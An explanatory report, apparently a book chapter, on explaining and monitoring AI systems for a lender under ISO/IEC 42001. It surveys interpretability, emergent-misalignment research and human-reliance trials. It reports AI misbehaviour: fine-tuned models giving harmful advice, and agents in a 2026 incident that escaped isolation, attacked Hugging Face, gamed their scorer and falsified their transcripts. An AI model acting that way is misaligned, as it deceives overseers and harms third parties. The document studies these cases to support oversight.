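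A lender that runs an open model on its own computers can use all of this. The website Neuronpedia offers ready-made natural language autoencoders for several open models, and Anthropic has released the code for training new ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have published their lens for an open model from the Qwen family. A gender probe would be a reasonable first project for one engineer.

A lender that buys a closed model through an online service receives only text, so it can't train a probe, test an intervention or check the supplier's claims about the model's internals. Outside investigators can be in the same position. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, worked from about 1,300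 transcripts. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. METR also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Access to the activations would have given investigators a source of evidence that the agents hadn't been able to edit. It might still not have been enough to explain what happened, since Henry also quotes the Google DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle" with long tasks of this kind.

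Customers of closed models therefore have to rely on their suppliers for evidence from inside the model. Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers bought models, so the lender has grounds to ask for this evidence. It could send the supplier a set of past applications, with the applicants' consent or with invented names, and ask how well a probe recovers gender from the activations and how far refusal rates move when the supplier removes the direction the probe found. Few suppliers are likely to agree to this for a small customer. A supplier that agreed would still be testing its own model, so the lender should also swap the names on the same applications and see whether the recommendations change, which it can do without anyone's permission.

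## What studies of emergent behaviour show

A lender that swaps the names on applications already suspects that gender matters, but researchers studying emergent behaviour usually have no suspicion to start from, because nobody specified the behaviour or was looking for it. They have still explained several cases well enough to change what the systems did. Some causes lay inside a single model, and others in how several models worked together.

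### Harmful answers from insecure code

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes an early 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. In this experiment, each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for code with an answer that contained a security flaw, and nothing in the data pointed out the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also praised Nazis and, when a user complained about her husband, suggested muffins laced with antifreeze.

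After the extra training, GPT-4o gave clearly harmful answers to 20 percent of a selected group of questions and 5.9 percent of a larger group. Without that training, it almost never did. The researchers named the effect *emergent misalignment*. Another team fine-tuned models on bad medical or financial advice and got harmful answers 40 percent of the time.

Betley and co-authors found this by accident. They had prompted the model to rate its alignment with human values, and its rating was 40 out of 100, so they tried unrelated questions. A developer who had tested the model only on coding would have found only that it wrote bad code.

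### Ten features out of 2.1 million

A few months later, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced the effect to a small number of internal features. They worked at OpenAI, so they had GPT-4o's weights from both before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool described in the last section for breaking activations into features, and proceeded in four steps:

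1. They ran both versions of the model on 44 test questions and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had risen most, out of 2.1 million.
3. They steered the model with each feature. This means replacing the activations h with h + s·d, where d is the feature's direction and s sets the strength. A positive s should make the original model give harmful answers, and a negative s should stop the fine-tuned model from giving them. They limited s so that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent.
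4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects and read the texts that activated each one.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several others related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code without a warning, so strengthening the villain reduces the error during fine-tuning. This would also change the model's answers on subjects unrelated to code, such as Nazis and husbands.

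Other results fit this account. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment, even though the model receives only a score for each answer, which carries very little information about how a villain talks. A "bad boy" persona appeared in the chains of thought of some reasoning models trained this way. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features produced harmful answers up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

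*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any fine-tuning and compares their effects with those of random directions. This addresses the possible objection that the persona is only a label for a model that has already gone wrong. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards.

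The toxic persona feature is probably the best example so far of a useful partial explanation. Wang and colleagues could use it to increase or reduce the misaligned behaviour, and they could also monitor it. When they mixed correct and incorrect training examples, their tests found no harmful answers until somewhere between 25 and 75 percent of the data was incorrect, but the feature was already noticeably more active at 5 percent. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored zero on the main test for misalignment.

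Reversing the effect was easy and did not depend on the features. Training for 35 steps reduced the share of harmful answers to 0.1 percent with secure code and to 0.5 percent with correct health advice.

### What the persona account leaves out

That reversal was incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests and still give harmful answers when a prompt resembled the insecure training data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

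Mixing good data with bad had the same result. GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was 90 percent insecure code gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary prompts, but to 25 percent when asked for the Python format. In another test, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes containing poison. None of the model's answers to "I feel bored on a road trip" were harmful, but 8.7 percent were when the trip was a fishing trip.

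Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment even when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code. At the same percentage, Wang and colleagues saw the persona feature rise while their tests still found no misalignment. The two teams used different mixtures, so the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the feature was detecting a real fault that the tests had missed.

The account also does not explain why a few thousand training examples affect so much other behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes that question as open, and notes that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes an experiment that could distinguish the two accounts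 by combining harmful fine-tuning with training that preserves the differences between characters.

It is also unclear how features lead to particular behaviours. In Wang and colleagues' models, different bad datasets led to different mixtures of harmful behaviour, and no mixture matched the effect of any one feature. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately fine-tuned models have similar directions in their activations, but that earlier work had not established whether the same components produce the misalignment in each model.

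Some researchers doubt that the effect is very robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Models' apparent recovery after a handful of good examples was largely due to the good and bad examples having different lengths. The study also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it uncommon across four other model families. The persona account is therefore well supported for GPT-4o and some open models, but may not apply to the model a lender uses.

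Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had a fairly easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and could produce it on demand, and the fine-tuning was brief. They also had a copy of the model from just before it went wrong, which few deployers have.

### Teams in which nobody checks

Looking inside a model helps less when the same model behaves well alone and badly in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, and an untreated case is fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. This is impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at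 least 27, which costs

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings. In one version, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, and all nine ran on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

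To find out why, the researchers had another model read each agent's transcript and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. They then compared single agents with teams again, taking these behaviours into account one after another.

| What the comparison takes into account | Single agent's lead over the team, in percentage points |
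|---|---|
| Only which model the agents ran on | 24.1 |
| Also whether any agent tested the finished program | 18.4 |
| Also whether any agent noticed the harm | 16.8 |
| Also whether any agent tried to fix it | 3.9 |

The three behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap, or (24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1. Srinivasan and colleagues call the cause *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders who don't help because others are present. Each coder looked after its own module, and none was responsible for the safety of the whole program.

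The 84 percent comes from correlations. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its notes even though it had to support each one with a quotation. The interventions are better evidence. Peer review didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider safety. Putting one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points.

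Teams also did worse on another task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, but the three behaviours explained the gap less well there. They consistently explained part of it for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points. All five were Claude models, so other model families may behave differently.

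### Agents that work for different people

Srinivasan and colleagues studied agents with a shared goal, while *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user and had to share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios. When agents serving different researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, against 64 percent for the coordinator. Larger teams also had more idle members. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

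The group orders show most clearly how the cause of a failure can lie in the interaction between agents. In each scenario, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94 percent of completed orders and bookings, someone had sent this request to the agent that finalized the purchase. But the request had reached that agent's working text in only 47 to 67 percent of cases, because agents often checked out before messages sent to them arrived. When the request arrived too late, the final order was much less likely to match it.

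Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agent honoured the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the rule. Even an entirely accurate attribution graph of the agent's decision to check out could fail to reveal the problem, because the missing message was never among the agent's inputs.

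*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides an even clearer demonstration. In groups of nine, each agent chose to request resource A, request resource B, or wait. A group completed all eight of its jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Each agent's prompt contained a number. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number. In the other, the experimenters redistributed the same prompts so that every agent in a group saw a different number. Total demand for A hardly changed, at 160 and 158 requests out of 216, but the mixed groups had a better spread of choices, and nine of the 24 completed every job. Because the full set of prompts was identical in both conditions, an explanation of the difference has to include how the agents were grouped, as well as why each agent made its choice.

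Some team failures have a different kind of cause. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic scenarios, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. In 80 percent of the cases where the relevant facts arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time, at least one agent knew all of those facts. Three instructions, including one telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, raised the success rate from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent. Much of the problem seems to have been how each agent set its priorities, which someone could have found by studying a single agent.

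### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Researchers can change the team in an experiment and run it again, but after a real incident they may have only records. The OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices trying to work out what the agents had done and why.

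The investigators had the transcripts mentioned in the last section, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and the contents of the board, more than 70,000 messages and files. They could follow how an idea spread by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. To see how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

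Missing records had already misled them once. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts and took "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, for a project stage. The fuller set showed that it was an agent's name.

The agents' motives were harder to establish. The investigators had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label every reason they could find. Ninety-seven agents showed an interest in how their test was scored, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping their peers. METR concluded that learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive, but the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

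Many agents tried to falsify their own records. In the cases that METR saw, the aim they stated in their reasoning was always to fool the automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts to check how they had reached an answer. OpenAI had never set up such a check. Without that reasoning, the falsification would have looked worse, like an attempt to hide from people. A chain of thought can leave things out, as the hint tests showed, but this reasoning is somewhat better evidence than usual because the agents seemed to assume that nobody would score it and showed no interest in disguising it.

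METR acknowledges several weaknesses in its investigation. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that they had been deceptive. Since nobody could query the main model, the investigators also couldn't test a motive by changing the situation and seeing whether the agents still behaved the same way. The explanation of why the agents acted as they did is therefore a well-supported guess, although the account of what happened on the board is fairly solid. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies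 on hard tasks.

These cases give some idea of what an organization would have to keep.

| To explain | Records needed |
|---|---|
| A change caused by fine-tuning | The model before and after, the training data and the test prompts |
| A fault that no agent in a team fixed | Each agent's instructions and full transcript |
| A request that an agent ignored | When the message was sent, and what the agent had in front of it when it acted |
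| A motive | The raw reasoning, and the messages each agent wrote and read |

The event logs in control A.6.2.8 of ISO/IEC 42001 would cover only part of this, and the guidance on these logs doesn't mention messages between agents. The logs also need to be stored where the agents can't edit them.

### Whether emergence rules out explanation

Behaviour that can't be found in any one part of a system can still be explained by the parts together. Neither of the two booksellers' programs described at the start contains the price spiral, but their pricing rules together explain it completely. The absence of emergent behaviour from the individual parts is therefore not enough to show that it is unexplainable in principle.

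The AI cases are messier but support the same conclusion. Harmful answers that seemed unrelated to insecure code can be explained by the characters the model had learned to imitate, and the teams' failures can be explained by who was responsible for what and when messages arrived. Researchers used each explanation to change the outcome, which would be hard to understand if the behaviour had no explanation. The evidence therefore favours the view that emergence moves the explanation to another level.

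These are the cases that worked, and controlling a behaviour isn't the same as understanding it. No experiment can prove that every emergent behaviour has an explanation short enough for people to use, and nobody has yet connected the persona features to the individual weights. But that is a gap in current knowledge, and it may be possible to close it.

The bigger practical problem is that the right level is hard to identify in advance. The clinic failures looked like a coordination problem but turned out to depend largely on how each agent behaved. Nobody could have predicted from the sepsis results that Mythos Preview would do comparatively well on the news task. Explaining a behaviour after it appears does little to help someone decide whether to deploy the system.

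Suppose the lender divides its work among three agents: one reads the applicant's documents, one makes the recommendation and one writes the letter. A corrected payslip arrives a minute after the second agent has finished, and the lender refuses the loan. Each agent could faithfully explain its own output, and the letter could accurately report the reasons for the recommendation, but the applicant would still not learn that the refusal depended on the corrected payslip arriving after the recommendation.

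## What trials show about people who receive explanations

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. A loan officer can misread an accurate explanation of a network's score, or trust a bad recommendation because it came with a fluent explanation. Asking officers whether they like the explanations won't reveal either problem, so the most useful trials record what people decide.

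### How the trials work

Trials usually compare how people judge cases alone, with an AI's advice, and with both the advice and an explanation. Some researchers take the same people through all three stages in that order, while others randomly assign people to groups. The AI has to be wrong in some cases, and the researchers have to know which. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, took 27 people through all three stages on visual puzzles. Participants' accuracy was 37 percent alone, 50 percent with the AI's answer and 49 percent with an explanation as well. Their confidence rose only when the explanation appeared.

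In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) define *over-reliance* as the share of an AI's wrong predictions that people accept. People show *appropriate reliance* when they accept right predictions and correct wrong ones.

Suppose loan officers judge whether 100 past borrowers repaid, and the lender's network is right about 80 of them.

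| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions followed, out of 80 | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong predictions followed, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Agreement with the network | 72 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 64 + 12 = 76 | 70 + 6 = 76 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |

With explanations, the officers follow six more correct predictions and six more wrong ones, so they agree with the network more often but make no more correct decisions. A lender that tracked only agreement would conclude that its explanations were working. Both groups also do worse than the network alone.

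*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 320 participants, who used GPT-4o's predictions to judge whether students had passed a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. A neutral written explanation made participants follow the predictions more often but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement appeared to be with wrong predictions.

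Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) had 240 people assess used-car prices with an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations made their decisions more accurate, but mostly because people followed the AI more, whether or not it was right. Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. They followed the AI more when the two agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct.

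### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and co-authors published a large medical trial in *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states read short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays.

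One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so clinicians had a clue that something was wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0 percent baseline, in percentage points |
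|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2), so the heat maps may have undone more than half of the harm or none of it. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that biased advice harms diagnosis than that heat maps do not help.

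The heat maps may have failed because a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, connect it with age, and realize that the model was treating age as a sign of pneumonia. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

Other trials with specialists also found little benefit from explanations. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy alone, 87.7 percent with AI predictions and 88.5 percent with saliency maps as well, but the last increase was not significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates this trial as having a low risk of bias. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed a study of expert dermatologists in which explanations gave no benefit beyond the AI's advice. Combining independent human and AI judgments, with a tiebreak when they disagreed,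 raised accuracy by 3 points.

The medical results aren't all negative. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a study that varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct. Clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

### Clear models and an apartment with three bathrooms

A simple model's formula describes it exactly, whereas a heat map can misdescribe a network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether seeing the formula helps. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its formula or a black box. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature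 and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction, so in nearly all comparisons only the presentation of the model differed.

People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the amount added per bathroom. The researchers suspected that the formula overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. When they added a note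 that pointed out unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared.

This weakens one argument for replacing networks with scorecards. An officer can use a scorecard to work out an applicant's score, but the lender can't assume that officers will catch the scorecard's mistakes. A warning that an applicant is unlike past borrowers may help them more than the formula. But the participants were members of the public, and officers who used one scorecard every day would probably learn its weaknesses.

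### Results across many trials

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread within a group. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

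Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more than whether the person received an explanation. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and people using the AI with 69 percent. In another, people classified bird photographs with 81 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, explanations are least likely to protect people from the AI's mistakes when they are bad at the task and most need its help.

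The same researchers have since automated this kind of review in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI and included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone.

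Language models may explain themselves more usefully than older systems did, but the experiments being compared also differ in other ways, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory. The same result would appear if explanations made people follow a strong AI more often, even if nobody got better at spotting its errors.

Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 2024 data. Where people received explanations but never learned the right answers, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Where people received both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), though that estimate comes from only 24 results and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments varied feedback, so other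 differences between them could be responsible. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each decision whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. Loan officers would also find it hard to learn this way, because their feedback arrives so late.

### Explanations written by language models

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of text that users of language models see. They asked five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Few of the participants could solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, and half of the answers were wrong.

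| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

(The figures for wrong answers follow from the others.)

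Palod and colleagues found that over-reliance was highest when the explanation argued for the answer and lowest when it argued both sides. They conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this, because people who read the full chain of thought were just as accurate. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance.

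Two-sided explanations have some independent support. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw a language model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong, although this came from an exploratory analysis. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and co-authors in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. A loan officer might therefore benefit more from a link to the relevant bank statement than from another paragraph of reasoning.

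### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many explanations fail because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked. By this reasoning, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

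In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 percent. The explanation highlighted the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

The highlighted route had no clear effect on over-reliance in small or medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, 50 squares by 50, because following a coloured line is much easier than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help, since people had to trace them square by square. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

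Cohen and colleagues got a similar result with law-school admission questions. They tested groups of 20 people with an AI that answered 60 percent of the questions correctly.

| Measure | Answer only | Answer and language-model explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct answers | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Corrected wrong answers | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

This is a large improvement, and people with explanations outperformed the AI. Readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, which may be why explanations helped here and not on visual puzzles. But the groups were small, and people still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

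The benefit of an explanation also depends on how much it adds to what the reader already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier trials. Explanations helped people detect deceptive text but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because there the explanations added little to what people already knew.

In the maze studies, every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, which most explanations of networks don't provide. Even a faithful explanation may give people nothing to check. For example, "Your postcode added 10 points" can be a true account of a score whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so an officer can't use it to tell a good refusal from a bad one. An explanation can also help people catch errors without being faithful. An officer can check "The application states an income of 4,000 dollars, but the payslip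 on page 3 shows 2,400" in a minute, and it would be useful even if the network had never used the payslip.

### A trial the lender could run

The guidance in B.6.2.4 suggests evidence on whether people can adequately interpret a system's outputs, and a trial like these would supply it. The lender could randomly assign 90 loan officers to see the network's predictions alone, predictions with explanations, or predictions with scrambled explanations. If officers do as well with scrambled explanations as with real ones, they aren't using the content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which researchers shuffled the contributions of different features without telling the clinicians.

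Each officer would judge 40 past loans, including ten with wrong predictions. Some of the errors should be detectable by an officer, such as those caused by a mistyped income. No explanation could have revealed that a borrower would lose her job a year later.

The lender would record how often officers followed correct predictions, how often they followed wrong ones, and how long they took. It needs both rates. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its trial couldn't measure over-reliance because it included only cases where the advice was correct. Officers should also predict how the score would change if one input changed, which tests their understanding of the network more directly.

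A common rule of thumb gives the number of judgments each group needs:

16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average rate in the two groups and d is the difference worth detecting. To detect a fall in over-reliance from 60 to 45 percent, the lender needs 16 × 0.525 × 0.475 / 0.15², or about 180 judgments of wrong predictions per group. Thirty officers who each judge ten wrong predictions provide 300. The extra judgments are useful because answers from the same officer tend to be similar.

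B.6.2.4 also mentions people who are subject to decisions, so the lender should test its letters. It could show volunteers the letter citing the 40 percent debt limit and ask whether paying off debts would get the applicant a loan. Most would probably say yes, but the right answer is no for the applicant in the two-unit example. If the lender had decided in advance that 80 percent of volunteers must answer correctly, the letter would fail, and an auditor could see that it had failed.

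### What vignettes leave out

Errors are much more common in these trials than in most deployed systems. Half of the answers in Palod and colleagues' study were wrong. A loan officer might see one obvious error a week and be less alert to it. Trials can also exaggerate the harm from bad advice, because a clinician reading a vignette can't re-examine the patient or order another test, either of which might expose the AI's mistake in a hospital.

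Officers in a trial don't have a queue of applicants or a manager who asks why they overrode the score. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the tasks and participants researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory. In their 2026 analysis, online crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Most of these experiments also last only one session, so they can't show whether officers would still read the explanations six months later.

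## What observation of deployed systems shows about performance monitoring

A deployed system may run for years while its users, its inputs and the software around it change. Its owner has to find out from ordinary operating data whether it still works. Good public records show how this went for a sepsis warning tool that hundreds of US hospitals use and for several commercial language models. In both cases, the developers' own tests at some point made a system look better than it was in use.

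### From a metric to a repair

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves organizations to design their own monitoring under clause 9.1 and control A.6.2.6. A typical programme has five steps:

1. Choose a metric and the value that will trigger action.
2. Collect labels.
3. Compare the metric with the trigger and with earlier months.
4. If the metric has crossed the trigger, investigate.
5. Repair the fault, retrain the model, return to an earlier version or switch the system off.

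It is best to choose the trigger before any results come in, because a bad month is easy to explain away afterwards. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, which applies to Australian government agencies, requires monitoring against pre-defined metrics. (It also requires periodic checks that a system still meets its explainability requirements, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not.) *SMART*, a proposed template for documenting clinical AI, gives an example in which a hospital reviews its model every quarter and revalidates it if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10 percent.

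AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Reviews can also be continuous. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes testing a model on each new patient as the outcome becomes known, a method economic forecasters have long used.

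An investigation usually begins with simple causes, such as a missing data feed or a laboratory that has changed its units. The Norwegian Directorate of Health recommends checking that input data are complete and in the right format, and testing every new version of a model on a fixed set of cases. In an investigation, worse results than before on the fixed set mean that something in the software has changed, while worse results only on new cases mean that the cases have probably changed. Retraining may help with new kinds of case, but after a broken data feed it would only fit the model to bad data.

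### How many labels a monitor needs

Suppose a hospital's system checks 10,000 patients a month for an infection, and 500 of them have it. The system normally detects 400 of the 500, or 80 percent. One month it detects 350, or 70 percent. To judge whether this could be chance, the hospital compares the fall with the standard error, the typical size of random variation in a measured rate:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

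Here p is the normal detection rate and n is the number of infected patients the hospital has labelled. The 9,500 healthy patients don't count towards n, because the detection rate covers only infected patients. If the hospital has labelled every patient, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points.

Labelling everyone is expensive, so the hospital might have doctors review a random tenth of the patients. That sample would contain about 50 infections.

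| | Every patient labelled | A random tenth labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients with labels | 500 | 50 |
| Standard error | 1.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Size of the 10-point fall | 5.6 standard errors | 1.8 standard errors |
| Trigger set two standard errors below 80% | 76.4% | 68.7% |

The fall is clear when every label is available, but with only a tenth of them it may look like random variation. With that smaller sample, if the true rate has dropped to 70 percent, the measured rate will stay above the trigger in more than half of all months. The hospital could pool three months of reviews, which would reduce the standard error to 3.3 points and make the fall fairly clear. But by then the system would have missed about 150 patients it would previously have detected.

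Raising the trigger would catch the fall sooner but cause more false alarms. Even a trigger at two standard errors goes off by chance in about 2 percent of months, so a team that tracks 40 unrelated metrics can expect roughly one false alarm a month.

Reviewing only the patients the system flagged would take less work, but it would show the hospital only how many alerts were right. The hospital would also need to review a random sample of unflagged patients to estimate how many infected patients the system missed.

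### Inputs without labels

A common measure of data drift, which needs no labels, is the population stability index (PSI). Engineers divide an input into groups and calculate

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If half of the patients used to be under 60 and now 60 percent are, then

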